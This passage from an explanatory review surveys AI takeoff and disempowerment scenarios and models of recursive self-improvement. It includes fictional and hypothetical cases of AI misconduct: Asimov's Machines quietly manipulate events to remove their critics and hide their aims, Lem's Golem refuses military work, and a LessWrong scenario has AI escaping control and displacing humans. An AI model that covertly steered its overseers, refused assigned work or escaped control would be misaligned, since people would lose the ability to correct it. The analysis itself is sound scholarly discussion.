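In this future, power stays with whoever orders the services. A company that wanted a new aircraft would describe it, answer the design service's questions, and choose among the proposals. Generals and traders might let AI make split-second decisions, but Drexler sees much less reason for leaders to give up strategic decisions, because speed matters less there and they have time to judge the AI's advice.

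Drexler warns that in this world criminals and tyrants could order services too, that some services could be addictive, and that all of this could arrive sooner than people expect. He also observes that human organisations have the drives that Bostrom fears in machines, such as the drive to gather resources and survive. A dictator might use perfectly obedient services to conquer a country, even if none of the services had such drives.

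Drexler's claim that self-directed agents offer "no compelling value" looks weaker. Someone who wants to get rich might well prefer one agent told to make money over many services that each need supervision. Developers have also built general language models that translate, program and plan, and they now sell agents that work on long tasks with little help. AI development still resembles his description in other ways, since companies release fixed versions of their models and use AI for many separate research jobs. He makes a good case that fast improvement doesn't require a power-seeking agent. He gives much less reason to think nobody will build one, and he hopes that by the time someone does, people will have security services strong enough to contain it.

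### A century of progress in ten years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the outcome depends on more than giving AI the right goals. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they think this would cause many problems even if every AI did what people asked.

They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold. Each year, such a system costs a tenth as much to run as it did the year before, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power. If AI came to do as much research as all human researchers together, and its contribution then grew only fivefold a year, that contribution would be about ten million times larger a decade later.

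MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers getting in one another's way. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

The fivefold rate assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't set off an accelerating loop of improvements to its own software. The two authors give such a loop roughly even odds and think it would make progress faster still, but the future they describe doesn't depend on it. The weakest part of the calculation is its starting assumption that AI can do nearly all the thinking in research. They think this is likely within twenty years, but the benchmarks they cite mostly measure short, well-defined tasks.

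"A century of progress" is also an average across fields. They say the world could reach it through mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made no progress. A patient waiting for a drug might then notice much less progress than a mathematician would.

To show what such a pace would do to institutions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. (His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would have taken a much riskier course.) People would think no faster than before, so it would be like living through the actual century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

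MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who would hold power, which they think is one of the things most likely to go wrong. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would need few human supporters, and could copy the same loyalty into every new machine for centuries. Robots that build more robots could bring enormous wealth but also waste. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, their heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

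They don't think people can leave all of these problems to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some of the dangers could arrive before it does. Agreements to share power also have to be made early, presumably because nobody will want to sign one after winning.

Dario Amodei described a more hopeful version in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working many times faster than people, and called them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicted that they would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. They might prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. His dream scenario for poor countries was economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

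Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He named five limits:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some fields lack data, and no amount of thought can replace it.
- Some systems, such as chaotic ones, are too complex for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and fear slow things down, as they have slowed nuclear power.
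- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He expected intelligence to get around some of these limits, for example by designing better experiments, but never to remove them all. His estimate of a tenfold speed-up in biology is an informed guess, since he worked as a biologist before moving into AI, but he offers no calculation for it.

He was less confident about politics than about medicine, and saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. He wanted democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined them. This plan depends on one side dominating the others, so it comes closer to conquest than the rest of the essay suggests. He also admitted that people might eventually have no economic role. He mentioned possible remedies, including a universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems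 decide what to reward people for. The second would give those systems a great deal of power over people, even if they used it kindly.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden leap in AI, a plot by machines or even a single disobedient system. The paper holds that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't function without them. If AI does the work instead, people's influence fades without anyone abolishing it, because institutions and other people no longer need what they offer.

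In this future, AI companies keep improving their products in the ordinary way. The argument does not require a fast self-improvement loop, though one would leave less time to react.

The first step is economic. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students also have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon have, which leaves employers with even fewer skilled people to hire.

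In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that waited for wages to fall might have little time left to respond.

The outcome then depends on who owns the machines and what governments do. In the milder case, people live well on shares or state payments, but most economic activity serves AI systems and people have little say in it. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, though entertainment might still be almost free.

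The cultural step concerns how ideas spread. Until now, every song, religion and political movement has needed people to pass it on. This roughly limited the harm it could do, since an ideology that killed all its followers would die out too. But AI systems can write, select and spread ideas among themselves. The paper's early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

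Human culture could survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare its position to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

Citizens who lose their economic role could also lose political influence. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The same would apply to a government that taxed AI companies and employed automated police. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that didn't depend on them could ignore protests more safely. Elections might continue, but ministers might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what those laws meant.

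Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to protect the others often just moves the problem from one part to another. If the state taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, for example, people no longer go hungry, but they now depend entirely on a state that needs very little from them.

The oil comparison supports the argument but also suggests how countries might avoid that outcome. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. If countries give people secure rights and a share of the machines early enough, people might keep both. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its example only partly shows what would happen in a state that doesn't.

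In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let AI gradually push them aside. He objects that stories of gradual decline include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, just as customers who think a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If they feared losing their place, they could strike, ban products or elect new governments long before AI could replace them. He calls this a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

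He is right that history contains much more conflict than these scenarios. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that firms and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. A strike in one country wouldn't remove that competitive pressure, though an agreement between the main competitors might. Resistance could also make things worse, because a government that fears an uprising has one more reason to automate its police.

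Kulveit and colleagues want governments to start measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, people would have to either keep control of systems far more capable than themselves or arrange a future that turns out well for them without their control. The commentary treats the second as possible but extremely hard.

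### People who no longer need one another

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, which is based on a ten-minute talk, the philosopher Dan Williams tells what he calls a speculative story. He expects AI's most important effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", because such tools would weaken people's dependence on one another. He thinks it is a mistake to see AI as just one more technology that will worsen familiar problems such as misinformation, or to imagine it as an alien species that will threaten human survival.

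Suppose a woman often asks her neighbour for help with her computer, and he asks her to look over his letters. Neither is especially generous, but each has a reason to stay on good terms with the other. If an AI does both jobs better and never gets tired of being asked, they both save time, but they also lose their main reason to put up with each other's bad moods. If the same thing happens with teachers, colleagues, doctors, friends and lovers, each person makes a sensible choice, but everyone ends up surrounded by people who need them less.

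Williams is concerned that people will stop needing each other, whereas Kulveit's group, writing about gradual disempowerment, are mainly concerned that institutions will no longer need people. The future Williams describes could arrive even in a country with excellent laws and a generous basic income. It wouldn't require a fast loop either, because the tools would only have to become good and cheap, and AI companies would improve them to please their customers. Owners of the technology might gain power, but daily life would change however they used it.

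The story could be wrong if people value human company for its own sake. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, but people still play each other and watch human games. Needing others can also be harmful. A wife who depends on a violent husband, or a worker who depends on a cruel employer, would gain a lot from an alternative. The danger is greatest where people have been kind mainly because they needed something, and nobody knows how much human kindness depends on such need.

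### Machines that govern and machines that leave

Two works of fiction imagine what a superintelligence might do if it had no wish to conquer anyone. In both, a series of improving machines leads to an unusual outcome, though fiction can't show that such an outcome is likely.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines run the world's economy. Mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain to help with their calculations, then used it to design a more complicated one, and ten such steps produced the Machines. By then no human could check their reasoning. War and unemployment have disappeared, and elected officials carry out what the Machines recommend.

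Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much, and a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines know about the disobedience and allow for it. The Machines have caused just enough trouble to remove their opponents from important jobs, because they must protect humanity and believe that humanity needs them. They don't explain where they are leading humanity, since knowing might hurt people. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

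Asimov's Machines have roughly the goals their makers intended. People are safe and prosperous, but they have lost control so quietly that someone had to explain it even to their leader. This works only as long as the Machines are right about what is good for humanity. If they were wrong, nobody could prove it, and anyone who tried to correct them would soon lose their job.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined machines that lose interest in people. In *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth has no interest in military supremacy and refuses to do the work. The army hands it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists on evolution, the human mind and itself. An even greater machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all, and Golem eventually falls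 silent too.

Self-improvement is also a gamble in Golem's account, unlike in Good's chain. Golem describes higher levels of intelligence with gaps between them, and says a mind that rebuilds itself to cross a gap can't know beforehand what it will become or whether it will survive.

A powerful mind might want something other than territory, as in Lem's *Golem XIV*, though someone who believes in instrumental convergence would answer that even a machine devoted to philosophy needs electricity and would want to secure the supply. Daily life in the book goes on much as before, and governments keep their power. But real developers would retrain a machine that refused to work or build a more obedient one, so the machines that withdrew would soon be a small minority. Lem's future could last only if every sufficiently intelligent machine chose to withdraw.

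### Whether a gentle takeoff stays gentle

Even if superintelligence arrives smoothly and treats people well, that may not last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on LessWrong, accepts almost all of the optimists' assumptions. In its scenario, the first superhuman AIs are fairly kind, experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings, defences catch any AI that tries to run out of control, and Earth is a protected zone. However, the world has no single ruler, and nobody has completely solved the problem of giving AI lasting good goals. The post's author therefore expects most biological humans to die or die out within 10 to 80 years, or to have to give up their humanity to keep up.

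The reason is natural selection. People can copy and alter digital minds easily. Most of the resulting lines might be content with what they have, but a few will try to grab as much as they can, and their descendants will inherit the habit. Suppose that one mind in a million belongs to a greedy line that doubles every month, while all the others double every year. In less than two years, the greedy minds would be as numerous as all the others combined. The solar system would have plenty of room for everybody at first, but once it filled up, people would be occupying a planet that the greedy minds could use.

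The post compares this to *Factorio*, a video game in which the player builds factories on an alien planet. The author tried not to harm the native creatures, but their land held the oil, and clearing them away became increasingly tempting. Many empires have given in to that temptation, including some whose citizens thought themselves decent.

Selection is a real danger, but it could be stopped. Digital minds can copy their goals exactly, which animals can't do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a regime could use this to preserve its values for too long. Most minds could also agree to stop the greedy ones while they are still rare, just as people make laws against theft. According to the post, such an agreement would solve the problem if it came early enough. But minds that think so fast might go through thousands of years' worth of change in a single year, and the coalition would have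 to stay powerful indefinitely.

This leads back towards something like the god scenario, with one authority strong enough to police everyone. Robin Hanson objects that so much control could stop a great deal of valuable change as well as dangerous change. A reader who commented on the post doubted that anybody could plan it, and compared the attempt to seeing the first steam engines in 1712 and trying to make sure the Industrial Revolution went well. The comparison is a fair warning against detailed plans, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome, and the reader didn't claim that improvising would probably succeed.

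The post presents this as a moderately confident guess and describes the optimistic assumptions themselves as very unrealistic. The range of 10 to 80 years isn't based on a calculation. Still, the argument shows that a slow start guarantees very little about the outcome, because the extra time helps only if people use it to do something lasting.

### Whether a modest future is possible

Other critics find mild futures too ordinary to believe. They think AI will either stall or make the world profoundly strange, with no stable stage in between where machines can do anything a person can but jobs, laws and politics stay roughly as they are. For example, someone might expect AI to invent cheap meat without animals, but farmers' lobbyists to keep it out of the shops for decades. An AI that could do the research could also do the work of the lobbyists, their lawyers and the officials they lobby,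 so it makes little sense to assume that AI will revolutionize research but leave everything else unchanged. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about people who expect human-level AI soon but don't expect it to transform technology or industry.

AI might change society substantially even if its capabilities stalled. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if AI never became more capable than the best systems of 2026 but the cost of running it fell by three quarters each year. A job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Small businesses could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation, by analogy with what factories did to manual work.

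But they also leave room for a future in which AI is a normal technology. They point out that even a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might never cure ageing or upload human brains. They think AI may bring a series of large changes, at different times in different fields, rather than one great leap.

The objection is strong against a future in which AI does everything better than people and nobody's life changes much, but weaker against one in which AI is less capable than that or people decide to keep some roles for themselves. A country could have automated laboratories and still insist on human juries, teachers and members of parliament, accepting whatever it lost as a result. How long it could keep doing so would depend on what its rivals did.

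## How quickly one generation of AI could follow another

If every AI can design a better one, the length of the whole process depends on how large each improvement is and how long each AI takes to produce the next. The arguments so far have mostly been about the size of the improvements, and Ord thinks people have neglected the generation time.

### The arithmetic of generation time

If developers take 12 months to build the first new generation and each later one takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. Infinitely many would fit into 24 months. The schedule soon becomes absurd, with the eleventh generation taking about eight and a half hours and the twentieth about a minute.

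Now suppose no generation can take less than three months. The first takes 12 months, the next 6, and all the rest 3 each. If each is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability settles into ordinary exponential growth of 46 per cent a year.

In an intermediate case, the nth generation takes 12/n months, so the generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total has no limit. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. The table shows how many generations developers would have finished on each schedule.

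| Years elapsed | Each generation takes half as long | The same, but never below three months | The nth generation takes 12/n months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no limit | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | no limit | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | no limit | 12 | 30 |
| 5 | no limit | 16 | 82 |
| 10 | no limit | 36 | 12,366 |

After two years, the developers with the three-month floor are slightly ahead of those on the 12/n schedule. After five years, their AI is 4.6 times as capable as it was at the start, compared with nearly 2,500 times on the 12/n schedule. But by then the 12/n schedule requires a new generation about every four days.

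### What infinite growth would require

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement treat progress as continuous and assume that capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. Growth is exponential if the power is 1 and singular if it is even slightly higher, meaning that A reaches infinity on a definite date.

Ord objects that treating the feedback loop as a smooth flow means every tiny improvement starts helping at once, whereas real developers have to finish a model before they can use it. When he rewrites the loop as a series of steps, growth is singular only if capability has no ceiling and generation times shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time.

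The size of each gain hardly matters to this result. If generation times shrink as 1/n, capability stays finite on every date, even if each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. At that rate, an AI at level 10 would build one about a thousand times as capable, and the next jump would be far larger. But if generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

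Ord also criticises the usual equation for leaving out everything between exponential and singular growth. For example, if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. Such cases are rare exceptions in smooth models, but they are the normal form of very fast growth once the loop has separate steps. So if capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that would not show that it was heading for infinity.

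The mathematics is sound, but few people expected infinite growth, and a takeoff could be fast without it. If each generation takes exactly three months and raises capability from A to A + A², capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in 15 months. Ord himself warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration.

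He thinks a likely course is that AI shortens the generation time until that time reaches a minimum. Growth would speed up until then, continue at a fast but steady rate, and level off as AI approached some limit on capability. Nobody could tell from the early part alone how far growth would go, because that depends on later gains and generation times. He therefore suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

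METR's time horizon, a popular benchmark, could mislead people who use it to track AI progress. It measures the longest tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long those tasks take humans. The horizon would become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord points out that such an AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, so an infinite horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence.

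### The steps that take time

The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is changing. In Ord's examples, rewriting the program that organises the AI's own work can take seconds, designing a better training method and then training a new model with it takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips would take decades.

The fastest loop, in which an AI keeps rewriting the program around an unchanged model, is also the most limited. The AI soon runs out of useful changes, so Ord thinks it very unlikely that this loop could take off alone. Large gains have mostly required training a new model, which is hard to speed up. Each adjustment to a model's internal numbers depends on the earlier ones, so beyond a certain point extra chips do little to shorten the run. Developers then need more time to train the model on tasks and test it before they can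 trust it to help with its successor.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training from scratch takes months but think there may be ways around this. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, and might continue to shorten them. But developers usually want to use the gain to train a better model. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. If the next model would have taken three times as long to train with the old method, its run will still take 50 per cent longer on the same chips.

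An AI might discover a different way to learn. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so much quicker training may be possible. With present methods, however, each generation takes at least months, so a takeoff of a few days is implausible unless one new model is an enormous improvement on the last. A takeoff of a year or two fits this minimum much more easily. At four generations a year, capability would grow a hundredfold in a year if each model were a little over three times as capable as the one before.

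### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Economists usually set aside separate generations and ask whether software improves faster as it gets better. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, it does so only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each time software quality doubles, the larger supply of AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

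For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of software quality takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take 30 months. With β = 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the last, so ten doublings take 67 months. Under the equation, the first case is an explosion and the second is a fizzle, but both produce a thousandfold improvement in less than six years. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters much less in the first few years than in the distant future.

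*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes two ways of estimating r, both of which compare the growth of research output with the growth of research effort. If effort doubled while software became four times as efficient, r would be 2.

Their first method measures effort by the number of papers published in a field. It produced the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues used, and the wide ranges around them. Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort because a field can depend on research outside it. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, which owe a great deal to image recognition research that a count of language papers leaves out.

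The other method uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing took two-thirds of the research budget, and they use an estimate that language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. With the two inputs weighted by their shares of the budget, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. This is slightly faster than efficiency grew, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

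This calculation ignores outside researchers, whose ideas OpenAI also used. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in the companies. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. The result also depends heavily on the estimated growth of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year for the main training run of the largest models to tenfold for the whole process. With the other figures unchanged, the lower estimate gives an r of about 0.8 and the higher gives 2.

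Forethought, which published Eth and Davidson's paper, summarises the evidence as suggesting that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are guesses about what software improvements alone could do after AI has fully automated AI research. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates of r, so they aren't independent evidence.

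The equation may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. The economist Charles Jones devised it for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but people now apply it to companies that might gain millions of AI researchers within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts no limit on how much research can be done at once. With infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, the equation would predict unlimited progress in five minutes, when in reality the copies would still be waiting for their first experiments.

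### When computing power falls behind

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If a company multiplies its AI researchers but not the computing power for experiments, the benefit depends on how well extra thought can substitute for additional experiments. In the table, computing power initially accounts for two-thirds of research effort, and both effort and the number of researchers start at 1.

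| Number of researchers | Effort if experiments aren't needed | Effort with moderate substitution | Effort with poor substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.50 |

With moderate substitution, effort rises only with the cube root of the number of researchers. Cleverer planning always helps a bit, but each equal gain takes more researchers than the last. Ho and Whitfill show that this cuts the effective returns to a third of r, so even an r of 1.9 becomes about 0.63 and progress slows down.

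If researchers are a poor substitute for computers, research effort never passes 1.5, however many researchers there are. Once they have planned every experiment as well as possible, they can only wait for computers to run them. New ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stays flat, so progress can't keep accelerating, whatever the value of r.

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to find out by comparing what companies bought as the relative prices of labour and computing changed. The results were inconclusive, but experiments clearly use a lot of computing. By one estimate, they took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs took 10 per cent.

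Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, so the original condition, r above 1, applies again.

This reply works only if small experiments remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, their experiments must grow with those models, and better software saves them little. Hans Gundlach and colleagues give some reason for concern, having found that algorithms had improved efficiency much more for large training runs than for small ones. An invention might therefore be worth little to a company that couldn't keep adding computers.

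Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software quality. If compute is stuck at 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding, which is that developers had good reason to look for methods that worked at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

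Experiments could help settle how quickly one generation of AI could follow another. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests, and they have little reason to publish the results.

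### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use a definition that avoids some of the arguments about what recursive self-improvement means. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation of research doesn't by itself meet that definition.

To find out whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, they multiply three quantities:

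- the returns to research, meaning how much more efficient software becomes when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

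They put the returns to research at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Records of past models suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must also double research effort, which means about 15 per cent more effort per point.

The observed gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. If that's right, and the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham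 and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, and research also depends on more than how fast staff work. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. As an invented example with the same average, suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to 4 times its original level over the last six. Each of those last six points would have added nearly 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

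The assumed returns to research matter just as much. If software became ten times as efficient each year rather than three, the returns would be about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent a point, and the observed 9 per cent would be enough. But if total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows what companies would have to measure, but the present data don't settle whether they are above or below the threshold.

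Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's computing needs to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help more with some parts of training than with others.

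They also think progress might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, but be much slower on everything else. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at running a hospital or inventing a new theory. That would be an acceleration, but it wouldn't yet lead to superintelligence.

In another loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, and power shortages or local opposition to data centres could hold it back. But it could ease some of the computing shortages that would otherwise stop the software loop.

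### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by treating improvements somewhat like infections. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev's version asks how much further improvement each improvement causes:

reproduction number = (χ × a) / σ

Here, a is how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If better AI could raise productivity by 3 units, half of that survived, and σ were 1 unit, the number would be 1.5 (3 × 0.5 ÷ 1). The threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

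Burtsev adds an explicit delay between an improvement and the research it helps. When research is already very fast, this delay limits how quickly gains can multiply. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can't double faster than every six months, however many researchers the company adds. With the same delay and a reproduction number of 1.1, doubling takes at least 3.6 years. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 and notice nothing unusual for some time.

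A company can progress very quickly because it has more money and computers, even if its reproduction number is below 1. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic therefore wouldn't by itself show that improvements had begun to sustain one another.

To show what the model can do, Burtsev starts from a future in which AI doesn't help with its own development. Human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. He then adds feedback of different strengths, always with a six-month delay:

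| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

He chose the strengths, which no one had measured, to illustrate different kinds of future, and he also chose where to place human-level AI and superintelligence on his scale. In the table, when the strength is 0.5, AI's help still removes almost 20 years from the later stage, even though the reproduction number never reaches 1. The table also shows that feedback with only a moderate effect on when human-level AI arrives can greatly change what follows, because its effects build up over time.

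The last row is less convincing because AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, which is shorter than one full cycle of the loop. This can happen in the model because capability rises smoothly, using gains from earlier cycles. Developers who had to finish training one AI system before starting the next might not be able to move that fast.

With a strength of 3 or more, the reproduction number is above 1 for a while and then falls below it, because Burtsev assumes that ideas become much harder to find as AI nears the limit of a given approach. A new architecture or scientific discovery could raise that limit and start another burst. Progress might then come in rapid bursts with slower periods between them.

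Improvements also spread from one company to another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and each unit of improvement at one also causes 0.5 units at the other. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. In Burtsev's model, therefore, progress could accelerate very quickly even if innovation comes from the whole economy, roughly as Hanson describes, and measurements inside a single company could miss the acceleration.

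A shortage of computing power can also slow this process. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the world has twice the computing power needed for human-level AI when that AI arrives, it will take almost 16 years to have enough for superintelligence, even if the software is ready in 12. But according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's supply of AI computing power has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the wait would be a little over three years.

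### The pace assumed in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a possible rapid succession of models month by month. It expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 4 means that a company makes as much progress in one month as it would in four without AI's help.

A fictional company called OpenBrain has a multiplier of about 1.5 in early 2026, thanks to a model called Agent-1. In March 2027, it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and the multiplier reaches 4. By September 2027, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the multiplier is 50. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

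The scenario accounts for bottlenecks. The 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but research becomes only 50 times as fast because the copies share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. From Agent-2 onwards, OpenBrain avoids some of the delay of training each model from scratch by continuing to train the existing model and updating it every day.

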